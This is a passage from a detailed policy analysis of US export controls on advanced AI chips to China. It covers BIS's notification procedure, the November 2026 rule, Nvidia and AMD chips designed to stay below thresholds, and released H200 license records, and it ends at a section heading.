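The United Arab Emirates, the country Covington was writing about, shows that country groups don't always determine whether a license is required. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that BIS removed the UAE from D:3 and D:4 on July 10, 2026. Leaving D:4 would normally have ended the license requirement for advanced chips, but BIS kept the requirement for the UAE, except for approved parties.

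### Five more countries

Besides rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, the November 2026 rule adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. None of these countries is in D:1, D:4 or D:5. BIS included them because it saw an unacceptable risk that buyers there would divert chips, meaning that they would pass them on to prohibited users. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. (The rule writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where earlier rules wrote "AI", because of an executive order on terminology.)

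The requirement for the five countries does not apply to chips for companies headquartered in the United States or their subsidiaries, if the seller meets certain reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore equip its own data center in Malaysia without a license for each shipment. These reports are separate from a NAC notice, which BIS must clear before the chips ship.

### Did the November rule change NAC?

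NAC and ACA have probably both survived, because they are older than the AI Diffusion Rule. The license exceptions that BIS removed in November are more likely to be among the three that the rule created. Morrison Foerster says BIS kept one of those three, Advanced Compute Manufacturing.

It is harder to tell whether BIS restored their earlier wording, which matters for the five countries. The rule's summary says sellers will need a license for those countries, but that does not rule out an exception. BIS's May guidance also described a license as required while allowing exceptions.

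NAC probably doesn't cover an ordinary Malaysian buyer. Its 2024 wording applies to Macau, D:5 countries and companies headquartered in them, and a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent is in none of these categories. ACA is a better candidate, depending on which version of its wording now applies:

- If BIS restored the 2024 version, ACA covers D:1 and D:4 destinations. None of the five countries is in either group, so a seller whose chip falls under the new requirement would need a license.
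- If BIS kept the wider list of destinations from the AI Diffusion Rule, ACA may cover all five countries, and the seller would need neither a license nor a notice.

Under the first version, a seller would need a license to send RTX 5090s to a computer shop in Kuala Lumpur but could send the same cards to a shop in Shenzhen after a cleared notice. BIS wrote in 2023 that it wanted to avoid harming civilian trade, and there is no obvious reason for it to treat a Malaysian gamer more strictly than a Chinese one. That suggests BIS intended ACA, or something like it, to cover sales like the Malaysian one. But BIS has made drafting mistakes in these rules before, such as leaving 4A090.b empty in 2023, so an exporter should not rely on what BIS probably intended. Unless section 740.8 as amended clearly covers the five countries, the exporter should plan on applying for a license.

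An L40 might not need an exception. BIS put the new requirement in section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A)(1). In June 2026, part (A) of that paragraph covered 3A090.a chips and part (B) covered 3A090.b chips. If BIS kept this division, the requirement for the five countries applies to the RTX 5090 but not to the L40. But the division seems to come from the AI Diffusion Rule, most of which BIS has removed, so part (A) may now cover both. Morrison Foerster describes the requirement as covering advanced computing items generally, which fits the broader reading.

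The rule's 30-day savings clause gives some protection to shipments that were already on their way when the rule took effect, if they meet the clause's conditions.

### Data centers with Chinese customers

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could use American chips remotely through a provider in another country. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Malaysian company with no Chinese owner could buy chips, install them near Kuala Lumpur and rent access to them to a customer in Beijing. The headquarters test did not prevent this because the buyer was Malaysian.

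Under the new section 744.24, a seller needs a license if it knows that a data center will use the chips to provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. BIS will review applications case by case. "Knowledge" under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking questions.

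The control covers both 3A090.a and 3A090.b, so it applies to the whole notification band. These are the smallest numbers of chips that exceed the threshold:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia L40 | 2,896 | 4,144 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 1,790 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 758 |

A seller also has to consider chips outside its own order, because the threshold applies to the total access a data center provides. If a data center already provides 11,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies, another 400 cards with a TPP of 4,000 each could raise that to 12,600,000. Morrison Foerster adds that the total can include linked data centers, which share resources and balance work between them. An operator can't stay below the threshold just by splitting the chips between two linked data centers.

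It is less clear whether computing power provided to several Chinese customers should be added together. Parts of BIS's explanation refer to computing power for "an entity", while others refer to "companies". A data center that provides 7,000,000 TPP to each of two unrelated Chinese customers would be below the threshold if they are counted separately but above it if they are counted together. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up computing power as important subjects for public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

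The control also applies when a data center changes how it uses its chips. If it starts renting enough of them to Chinese companies, its owner or operator may need a license, even if they took no part in the original export. Data centers that already provided that much computing power have from November 19, 2026 to February 17, 2027 to get a license. If they continue without one after that, they may face future export restrictions. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

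A NAC notice probably isn't enough for a shipment that needs a license under section 744.24, because NAC generally does not override part 744. Suppose the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese cloud company orders 5,000 L40s, with a combined TPP of 14,480,000, to run its parent's services. Before November 2026 the seller could have notified BIS under NAC, but now it would probably need a license.

The same may be true of large data centers inside China. BIS describes the control as covering data centers "wherever located", which appears to include a data center in Chengdu that serves Chinese companies. If so, the new control limits how much computing power a Chinese data center can build up through NAC. BIS may not have intended this, since it says in its press release that the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing controls. But the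 wording is broad enough that a seller should ask BIS before using NAC for a large order from a Chinese data center.

### Five sample buyers

The table shows how these rules apply to a small order of RTX 5090s for ordinary civilian use. It assumes that no buyer is on the Entity List, that no data center exceeds the new threshold and that the November 2026 rule kept the 2024 scope of NAC. Vietnam has long been in D:1, but if it were removed and no special requirement like the UAE's applied, the Vietnamese company would not need ACA, and the seller still would not have to give notice.

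| Buyer | Just before November 19, 2026 | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company in China | Notice under NAC | Notice under NAC |
| Its subsidiary in Singapore | Notice under NAC | Probably notice under NAC |
| Vietnamese company in Vietnam | No notice; ACA available | No notice; ACA available |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Neither license nor notice | License, unless ACA now covers Malaysia |
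| US company's office in Malaysia | Neither license nor notice | Neither license nor NAC notice, if the seller meets the reporting requirements |

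## Did chip makers use the band or design products to stay below it?

Nvidia mostly designed products to stay below the notification band. It sold China a series of chips and gaming cards that each fell a few percent short of the band, in some cases by giving up a lot of speed. AMD also made reduced chips for China, though less is known about them. Very little is public about who has shipped chips to China under NAC.

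### Three data-center chips

In early November 2023, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had samples of three new data-center chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2, and would start mass production within a month. NAC took effect on November 17, so Nvidia had chosen these designs before any exporter could find out how BIS would treat a notice. Nvidia declined to comment at the time, according to Fierce Electronics. The H20 later reached Chinese customers, and a retail website listed the L20 and L2, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around U.S. export bans*.

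Nvidia could move this fast because it used dies it already made and limited their performance. The H20 has the same GH100 die as the H100. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Preps More Hopper AI GPUs For Chinese Market* (2023) lists the H20's speed as 296 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers with sparsity. TPP is calculated from the speed without sparsity, which is half that, or 148 trillion, so the H20's TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. The die measures about 814 mm², so its performance density is about 2.9. If the H20 were 1.4 percent faster, it would reach a TPP of 2,400 and enter the band.

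The table gives the same calculation for all three chips, using their published speeds without sparsity. The last column shows the highest TPP at which a data-center chip with the same die area could still ship after a notice.

| Chip | Speed × bits = TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Limit it stays under | Highest TPP with a notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 | 4,799 |
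| L20 | 239 × 8 = 1,912 | 609 | 3.14 | Density of 3.2 | 3,605 |
| L2 | 193 × 8 = 1,544 | 295 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 | 1,746 |

Each chip is within 4 percent of a different limit, so the engineers probably designed the chips around the rule's limits.

The L20 is the clearest case, because Nvidia already had a product in the band with the same AD102 die. That product, the L40, has a TPP of 2,896 and could go to China after a notice. Nvidia instead made a version that was a third slower and needed no notice. Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* attributes the L20's reduced performance to the 4,800 threshold, but the L20's TPP of 1,912 is far below that. It is just below 1,949, the TPP at which a chip with the L20's 609 mm² of silicon would enter the band.

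Nvidia gave up even more speed on the H20. The H20's GH100 die is so large that a version with a TPP of 4,799 would have a density of 5.90, just below the 5.92 at which a license is required. Nvidia could have doubled the H20's arithmetic speed and still used NAC. It gave up much less on the L2, at most about 12 percent.

The H20's TPP was almost 50 percent above 1,600, but it shipped without a license or notice because its die was so large. It is therefore misleading to treat 1,600 as the highest TPP that the rules allowed without either. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* seems to do this when it puts the H200's processing power at nine times more than the permitted maximum, which is about right if the maximum is 1,600.

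### Gaming cards

Nvidia did the same with its fastest gaming cards. The RTX 4090 was in the band, so exporters could still have sent it to China after giving notice. Instead, Nvidia replaced it in China with the RTX 4090D, which it announced at the end of December 2023. In the meantime, Chinese shops sold their remaining RTX 4090s at much higher prices.

The RTX 4090D has 14,592 processing cores, compared with 16,384 in the RTX 4090, and both cards have the same rated boost clock speed. Reducing the RTX 4090's TPP of 5,285 in proportion to the core count gives about 4,707 for the RTX 4090D, which is 2 percent below 4,800, the threshold at which Note 2 stops exempting gaming cards.

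Nvidia preserved the RTX 5090D's gaming performance by cutting only the speed of its AI arithmetic. The card keeps all 21,760 cores of the RTX 5090. Its advertised speed is 2,375 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers with sparsity. Without sparsity, the speed is half that, or 1,187.5 trillion, and multiplying by the 4-bit length gives a TPP of 4,750, 1 percent below the threshold. In one respect this is a good result for BIS, which wanted to limit AI performance without harming civilian trade, but it also means that sales of the RTX 5090D produced no notices.

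The notice procedure also works poorly for gaming cards. The exporter has to name the end user, but these cards usually pass through board makers, wholesalers and shops before anyone knows who that will be. An exporter could file a notice for a company ordering 500 cards for its design studio, but could hardly file one for cards that thousands of gamers would buy one at a time.

Nvidia (2026) also told investors that it warehouses a substantial portion of its products in Hong Kong and distributes them from there. Hong Kong counts as China under the EAR, so a card in the band needs a notice to enter the warehouse even if it will be sold in Germany. A maker with that supply chain has a strong reason to keep the cards it sells in China below the threshold and ship faster ones by another route.

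### AMD's reduced chip

In March 2024, Hawkins (2024) reported for Bloomberg that AMD had hoped for Commerce Department approval to sell an AI chip made for China but had met a "roadblock". The chip was slower than those AMD sold elsewhere, but officials told the company that it was still too powerful and needed a license from BIS, according to the version of the story in Taipei Times (2024). Tom's Hardware's *AMD's custom Instinct MI309 GPU for China fails export license test* identifies the chip as the MI309, part of AMD's MI300 series, and says its specifications were unclear.

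Without the MI309's specifications, it is hard to tell whether NAC played any part. The chip may have exceeded the band's limits. The full MI300X has a TPP of about 20,900, so AMD would have had to cut its performance by 77 percent to get below 4,800, and by 89 percent to get below 2,400. If AMD cut less than that, or if the density was still too high, the chip needed a license and a notice would not have helped.

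AMD more likely asked BIS how it would classify the MI309, or discussed the design with officials informally, than filed a NAC notice for a chip in the band. A failed notice would also have ended with BIS replying that a license was required. But the published accounts describe a request about a chip and don't mention a notice, which would concern a sale to a named end user. The reported objection was also to the chip's power rather than to a buyer.

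If the MI309 was above the band, we can conclude only that AMD misjudged the limits or hoped for leniency. If it was in the band, BIS rejected a product of the kind NAC was meant to allow, and other chip makers would have had good reason to avoid the procedure.

In April 2025 the Commerce Department imposed a new license requirement on the MI308, another of AMD's reduced-performance chips, and on the H20. This suggests that the MI308, like the H20, had been outside the existing controls.

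### Has anyone shipped under NAC?

Some exporters have probably used the band, but the public evidence does not identify them or show how much they shipped. BIS prepared for 3,000 notices a year, but this does not mean many arrived.

Nvidia's disclosures provide little evidence. Its annual report (Nvidia, 2024) again listed the L40 and RTX 4090 together with the A100 and H100, so investors could not tell that two of the products were eligible for a lighter procedure, or whether Nvidia used it.

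In its August 2026 filing, Nvidia described gaming and workstation cards going to China as "uncontrolled products". That description would not fit an RTX 5090, which is controlled but eligible for NAC. Nvidia also wrote that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's market for data-center computing. That statement would be hard to reconcile with large sales of L40s under NAC, at least by 2026.

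Smaller sales could easily go unnoticed in the filings of a company with $96 billion in quarterly revenue. The most likely users of NAC are probably server builders and specialist suppliers with a known customer, such as a foreign manufacturer that wants the same model of server in Shanghai as in its other offices. For that customer, a chip redesigned for China could be more trouble than a 25-day wait. Such sales may well have happened without any chip maker mentioning them to investors.

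### The letters of April 2025

The H20 shipped to China without a license or notice for more than a year. On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that the chip needed a license, and five days later it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. BIS published no new thresholds. The EAR allow it to tell an individual company that a particular export needs a license. This is faster than writing a rule and does not bind the company's competitors unless they also get letters.

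The requirement covered the H20 and any other chip with the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", in Nvidia's words. It applied to China, the other D:5 countries and companies headquartered in them. Nvidia said the government's stated reason was that the chips might go into a supercomputer in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* (2025). The Commerce Department confirmed that the requirement also covered AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips, according to Nellis and Freifeld's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

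This was expensive for Nvidia. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20 products in the quarter in which the letter arrived, as Nvidia (2025) reported, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. (Its first estimate had been $5.5 billion.)

The H20 thus went from needing no procedure to needing a license, the strictest one, without passing through the middle tier. The L40 remained eligible for a notice, even though its TPP is 22 percent higher than the H20's, because its memory is much slower.

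Nvidia's filing does not give numbers for the new limits. Press reports at the time, based on a message from Intel to its Chinese customers, put them at 1,400 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, 1,100 for links to other chips and devices, or 1,700 for the two combined. The H20's memory bandwidth is 4,000. The RTX 5090D, at 1,792, would also exceed the memory limit. In August 2025 Nvidia released a second version of that card with less memory and a bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes per second. If the reported limits are right, Nvidia had again designed a product to fall about 4 percent short of one.

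### What the thresholds missed

Neither TPP nor performance density measures how quickly a chip can read its memory or exchange data with other chips, and the H20 does both quickly. It has 96 gigabytes of memory, and its links to other chips run at 900 gigabytes per second, matching the H100 and more than doubling the H800. Once BIS dropped the interconnect test in 2023, Nvidia could restore the fast links and reduce arithmetic performance instead.

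Memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip can run a trained language model, because the chip has to read the model's weights again for each token. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, or 70 gigabytes in total. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes per second, enough to read all the weights about 57 times, so it can generate at most about 57 tokens per second for a single user. The H100 can read 3,350 gigabytes per second, which limits it to about 48 tokens per second.

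On this task the H20 is therefore about 19 percent faster than a chip with almost seven times its TPP. *Ban the H20*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, similarly reports that the H20's peak token output is 20 percent higher than the H100's on some workloads.

In this example, the H20 takes 17.5 milliseconds to read the weights for each token, but it can do the arithmetic, about 140 billion operations, in half a millisecond. If Nvidia had used NAC to double the H20's arithmetic speed, a single user would hardly have noticed.

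The H20's advantage disappears when a chip serves many users together, because the chip can read the weights once and use them for everyone's next token. The reading time stays about the same, but the arithmetic grows with every user. In the simplified example, which ignores the memory each conversation needs, the H100 becomes faster at about 45 simultaneous users. The H100 is also much faster for training, where arithmetic matters more. The H20 was therefore much worse at the task BIS had written the 2023 thresholds to restrict, but better at one that became more important afterwards.

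By 2025 Chinese companies wanted very large numbers of H20s. *The H20 Problem*, a paper from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, counted more than 1.3 million chips awaiting export, worth over $16 billion, for buyers including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. It also argued that Tencent had very likely broken existing rules on supercomputers by installing H20s in a facility used to train a large model. If so, some H20 exports already needed a license because of how the chips would be used, but an exporter might not know this. The April letter removed that difficulty by covering every H20 bound for China.

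### The H20 after the letter

The US government reversed course within months and began granting H20 licenses in August 2025, but by then the Chinese government was the obstacle. Its officials publicly questioned whether the chip had built-in vulnerabilities, which Nvidia denied, and the government restricted purchases. Nvidia has written that it could not sell its H20 inventory despite the licenses. Its sales to customers billed in China fell to $2.8 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2025, from $3.7 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune (2025).

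Designing chips to meet the US thresholds can also create legal trouble for a chip maker in China. In September 2025, Chinese antitrust regulators issued a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them degraded products to comply with US controls. The finding was based on conditions Nvidia had accepted when China approved its purchase of the networking company Mellanox.

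Sales of the more powerful H200, which the US began licensing in 2026, have also been unsteady. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the same generation to China in the quarter ending October 25, then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

For these reasons, the period from November 2023 to April 2025 is the best evidence of how the notification band affected chip makers. Since then, the letters and Beijing's restrictions have influenced sales so much that a lack of band chips in China would be weak evidence of NAC's effect.

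### Deterrence or bypass?

The band's lower limits kept a large amount of computing power out of China without BIS having to refuse a single notice, which supports the case for deterrence if the main concern is AI training. Without those limits, Nvidia could have freely shipped China a GH100 chip with a TPP of 4,799 instead of the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368. Across the 1.3 million H20s that the Institute for Progress counted, the difference is about 3.2 billion TPP, equal to the total for 200,000 H100s. This is an upper estimate for those chips, because Chinese companies might have ordered fewer if each had been faster.

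But BIS could have got the same result with one lower license threshold. It created a separate tier so that officials could review the buyers, and that review did not happen when Nvidia moved its products below the band. The rules would have required a notice for 400 L40s going to a hospital group, but they required none for hundreds of thousands of H20s going to China's largest technology companies.

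It is also unclear how much the notice requirement itself deterred chip makers. A maker planning a chip for China has to order silicon months before it knows whether BIS will clear each customer, so even a small risk of refusal can make a slower chip the safer choice. Choosing a slower chip sacrificed even less if buyers wanted to run trained models, because faster arithmetic would have helped them little. If the band had been based partly on memory bandwidth, Nvidia would have faced a harder choice between filing notices for the H20 and making it worse at running models, which was why many customers were buying it.

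The evidence suggests that Nvidia avoided the notification procedure and treated the tier's lower edge as an unofficial performance limit. The government was apparently dissatisfied with this result too, since it used the April letters to restrict a chip that met every published limit.

The published limits may still leave room for chips designed to stay below them. According to Morrison Foerster, the new control on data centers that serve Chinese companies covers chips in 3A090 and related entries. The H20's specifications place it outside all of those entries. Unless BIS has changed the thresholds or added another provision, a data center could use any number of such chips without falling under the new control, and the main restriction on sending them to China would still be letters that BIS has not published.

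## What do notifications let officials see?

A NAC notice gives BIS at least 25 days' warning of a sale that it might otherwise learn about only from a customs declaration, or not at all. How much officials learn depends on how many sales are reported and how accurate the notices are. Outsiders have little evidence on either.

### What officials can do with a notice

A notice covers the chip, the parties, and the volume and value of the shipment, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Census Issues AES Codes for Exports Under BIS License Exception NAC*. These details are unremarkable for a single sale, but BIS can compare notices from different companies, which the companies cannot do themselves.

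Suppose five exporters each sell 900 cards with a TPP of 4,000 to the same cloud company in Hangzhou. Each order has a total TPP of 3,600,000, which might look reasonable for a company of that size. Together the orders total 18,000,000, which is 50% above the threshold BIS now applies to data centers with Chinese customers. Each exporter knows only about its own order, while BIS knows about all five through the notifications, though it may have cleared the first few before it noticed the pattern.

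Officials can divide the value by the quantity to get a price per card. The 400 cards for the hospital group in Chengdu cost $6,000 each. If another exporter listed the same card at $12,000, officials might ask whether the boxes held faster cards. The higher price would only be a hint, because scarce cards also sell for more than usual.

Notices are less useful for spotting new products. BIS receives a chip's data sheet only when an exporter has a particular customer in mind. By then the chip is usually on sale, and anyone can read its specifications on the maker's website. BIS would learn more by talking to chip designers a year earlier.

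The most direct use of a notice is to stop a sale to a named buyer. An intelligence agency may know that a hosting company in Chengdu also works for a missile institute, while the seller probably does not. The notice gives officials a chance to connect the sale to the institute before delivery. Reviewers used notices this way in 1998, when they objected to computer sales to Chinese telecommunications companies that they believed had military ties.

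But the notice has to reach the people who know about the buyer. In 1998 nearly all the objections came from agencies other than Commerce. In an audit of BIS's resources through fiscal year 2024, GAO recommended that Commerce share all relevant information with the agencies that review license applications, and consult them before changing license conditions. Commerce agreed with the recommendations, which are about licensing. Incomplete sharing would probably do more harm under NAC, because reviewers have less time to ask for missing information.

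### How many notices has BIS received?

In October 2023, BIS forecast that the rule that created NAC would produce 3,000 NAC notices a year but only 200 license applications. So BIS expected to see most of the newly controlled trade through notices.

At that rate, reviewers would receive about 12 notices every working day and have around 200 open at any time. The forecast is about three and a half times the rate of computer notices in 1998 and 1999.

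The forecast may have been too high. BIS had predicted that its October 2022 chip rule would lead to 1,700 license applications a year, and admitted a year later that the number had been lower. It also made the NAC forecast before it could know that Nvidia would design its main products for China to stay below the band.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not appear to have published the actual number of NAC notices. It processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, but the report's summary of licensing has no separate figure for NAC. Exporters file notices on the same form as license applications, so the total may include them. If it does, 3,000 notices would be about a tenth of it. Paperwork estimates don't separate the notices either, because BIS assigned them to the same information collection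 as license applications. Press accounts of officials' testimony to Congress in 2026, which concentrated on the H200, have not included a figure.

Even a reliable count of notices would be an incomplete measure of the trade, because one notice can cover two sample cards or several years of estimated orders. 500 notices could therefore represent more computing power than 3,000. Measuring the trade would also require the quantity and TPP of each chip.

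### Sales and users outside the notice

The largest gap in what notifications show is in sales of chips below the band. Chinese companies ordered the H20 in enormous numbers, but those orders produced no NAC notices, and the annual report describes the chip as "unlicensed and uncontrolled" until 2025. Officials learned about the trade from other sources. A surge in notices would therefore be evidence of demand for band chips, but Chinese companies could still be buying other American AI hardware when there are few or no notices.

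The information in a notice gradually goes out of date after delivery. If the hospital group resells its cards under ACA, BIS's records will still list it as the end user. Officials could discover the resale by visiting, but they make few visits relative to the number of transactions they oversee. According to the same BIS report, the agency completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, across all the items it controls. Only 54 took place before a shipment, or roughly one for every 565 license applications, so a NAC buyer can expect officials to review its file without visiting its premises.

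When a cloud company buys band chips, the exporter also does not have to list any of the customers that will rent them, unlike an applicant for an H200 license. If the cloud company is small, BIS would have to infer the customers from the stated use, or ask. The November 2026 control on data centers helps only with the largest providers.

Notifications can also name false end users. A dishonest buyer can give a respectable name and a believable purpose, and an honest exporter may pass both on to BIS. Exporters may also not realize they need to file, because several holding companies hide the buyer's Chinese parent. BIS seems to have anticipated this. In 2023 it asked the public whether companies could get the information needed to determine where a foreign buyer and its ultimate parent were headquartered.

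Sometimes the exporter is the suspect. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people, including a co-founder and board member of Super Micro, with conspiring to export $2.5 billion worth of the company's servers to China through intermediary companies in Southeast Asia. The charges are unproven, and the account in the annual report does not identify the chips in the servers. But the alleged method would have worked for band chips too. Until November 2026, a seller that named a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent as the buyer did not have to file a notice, so officials would have had nothing to review.

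### Gaming cards rebuilt for AI

Gaming cards are hard to track because a workshop can turn them into something close to a data-center product after they arrive. In November 2023, Wccftech reported that Chinese factories were taking apart thousands of RTX 4090s, moving the processor and memory to new circuit boards, and fitting blower coolers, which push hot air out of the back of the card. The rebuilt cards fit closely together in a server, unlike the bulky originals.

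Workshops later began selling RTX 4090s with 48 gigabytes of memory, twice the original amount. A language model with 70 billion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 35 gigabytes, so it fits on one rebuilt card but would have to be split between two ordinary ones.

None of this changes the numbers in a notice, because the rebuilt card has the same processor and so the same TPP and performance density. Its legal category may change, however. If a workshop designs and advertises the card for AI servers, it has arguably made a data-center item that meets the limits of 3A090.a, and neither NAC nor ACA would cover its resale. A workshop in Shenzhen is unlikely to ask BIS to rule on the card's category.

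The figure of "thousands" for this trade is a press estimate, and nobody seems to have published a dependable total. A cluster of 5,000 RTX 4090s would have about the same combined TPP as 1,670 H200s, but it would be worse at training a large model because the links between its chips are much slower. It would be useful to a university or a military laboratory, but minor for a company like Tencent.

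NAC could not have revealed most of the cards in the 2023 reports, because they had probably entered China before November 17 of that year, while exporters could still ship them without notifying officials. A notice might expose a later scheme if someone ordered 5,000 cards for a design studio with 40 employees, but not if a buyer collected cards a few at a time from shops in other countries and sent them to China without declaring them.

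### The license records of November 2026

NAC notices are still not public, but Congress has released similar records for more powerful chips. On November 19, 2026, House Foreign Affairs Committee Chairman Brian Mast published information on applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), the applications covered 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved more than 879,000.

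*House panel releases records* (2026), an automated news report from J News Network, gives the exact figures as 3,444,160 chips requested and 879,868 approved, or about 26 percent. Its main totals agree with those from Reuters. The approvals covered 21 applications, an average of nearly 42,000 chips each, so the number of applications is a poor measure of the size of the trade.

From December 2025 through May 2026, the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Requests could be far larger. On December 19, 2025, eleven days after President Trump announced the new policy, Nvidia applied to send Tencent 445,000 H200s, more than half the number of chips that BIS later approved for all buyers.

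The entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped" and do not confirm any deliveries, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters that over 30 percent of the AI chips "sent to China" had gone to companies that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). His percentage is right for approvals, since the four companies account for 272,000 of the 879,868 chips, but the entries do not show that those chips were sent.

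Other evidence suggests that deliveries were far smaller. In February, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold a single H200 to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July, as Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reported, Jeffrey Kessler said that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. Reuters supplied the other entries in this table:

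| Date in 2026 | H200 deliveries to China |
|---|---|
| February 24 | None |
| May | None, although about ten companies had clearance to buy |
| July 14 | "Very few" |
| By November 19 | About 10,000 at each of several large internet companies |

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25. If all of them were H200s at an assumed $30,000 each, that would be roughly 80,000 chips, or about 9 percent of the number approved. With shipments now stopped, most of the approvals will probably go unused.

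The label "Approved, not shipped" was probably accurate in May and partly out of date by November. BIS prepared the summary on May 11, before the first known deliveries, and nobody updated it before the committee published it six months later.

Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), citing Bloomberg Law, reports that the Pentagon added some of the approved buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared their licenses. A reader who compares the approvals with the current list would overestimate how much officials had ignored. BIS would face a similar problem with old NAC clearances, which have no expiry date.

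The names of intermediaries may be the most useful part of the release for investigators. According to J News Network, the committee singled out three firms on Nvidia's applications (Maginfra, New Matrix Information Technologies and Aivres Systems) because public reports had raised questions about the risk of diversion. The release's phrase "possible chip-smuggling fronts" is an allegation, not a finding. Outsiders could check the names only because the applications listed them. A NAC notice may contain less of this information because BIS does not allow distributors as parties to a notice. Honest exporters will therefore avoid using distributors, while dishonest exporters have a reason not to disclose them.

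### Cleared quantities and actual shipments

NAC data would overstate deliveries much as the license records do. If the hospital group orders only its first 100 cards, BIS's file will still contain a clearance for 400.

For goods that leave the United States, officials can correct for this by adding up the customs filings that carry the exporter's confirmation number. Reexports from Taiwan normally involve no such filing, so BIS may have nothing to compare with the cleared quantity. This gap is serious because factories in Asia make the chips and Asian distributors often handle them.

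The H200 records also show how counting refusals can overstate what a control achieves. BIS left about 2.56 million of the requested chips unapproved, but it did not necessarily keep that many out of China. Some requests may have overlapped, some may still have been pending, and Chinese buyers took only a fraction of what BIS did approve. A count of refused NAC notices could mislead for the same reasons.

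### Who else can see the notices?

BIS can know a great deal that the rest of the government and the public do not. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind most of BIS's powers, requires it to keep the information confidential. This makes commercial sense because a notice contains a company's customers, quantities and prices, which its competitors would like to have.

Congress can get around the restriction. According to *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (2025), from the Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks, Commerce must hand over any information obtained in administering the EAR if the chair or senior minority member of an appropriate committee asks for it. Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren used this power in December 2025 to demand records on the H200 decision. They list license applications, approvals and supporting evidence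 as examples of what the law covers. BIS also obtains NAC notices in administering the EAR, so the power very likely covers them too.

Lawmakers who receive license information are not always free to publish it. By March 2026, Warren and Meeks had read Nvidia's first H200 license and said it showed the risks of the policy, but disclosure restrictions kept them from giving details, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia's H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026). Mast released the records to the public eight months later, using his authority under the same act.

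A chairman could probably release NAC notices in the same way, but none seems to have tried. The H200 decision was a political fight over some of the best-known chips, and a shipment of a few hundred L40s to a hospital group would attract much less interest. The public is therefore unlikely to see NAC notices if their release depends on a chairman's interest.

Regular reporting has not supplied the missing information. A law passed in 2025 requires BIS to send Congress a yearly report on certain license applications, but it is uncertain whether NAC notices count. BIS's annual report covers approvals for companies on the Entity List, but exporters generally cannot use NAC for those companies.

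More disclosure could also reduce the number of notices. In Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer* (2025), a trade lawyer warned that the new report might make exporters more cautious about applying for licenses. The risk may be greater for NAC, because a Chinese customer that doesn't want Congress to see its name can often buy a slower chip that needs no notice.

Publishing totals would avoid most of this risk, and there are precedents. In July 2024, BIS released figures on applications involving Chinese companies on the Entity List. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Releases Licensing Data, Says It Revoked 8 Huawei-Related Licenses This Year* (2024) reports that BIS reviewed 3,934 of these applications between 2018 and 2023 and approved 2,641, worth about $335 billion. GAO's 1999 audit also gave the number of computer notices and the outcome of the reviews. BIS could publish the number of NAC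 notices it has received, cleared and refused without naming a buyer. Given the confusion over the H200 records, it would be best to include the number of chips that exporters later declared at customs.

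## How much delay and uncertainty does notification cause?

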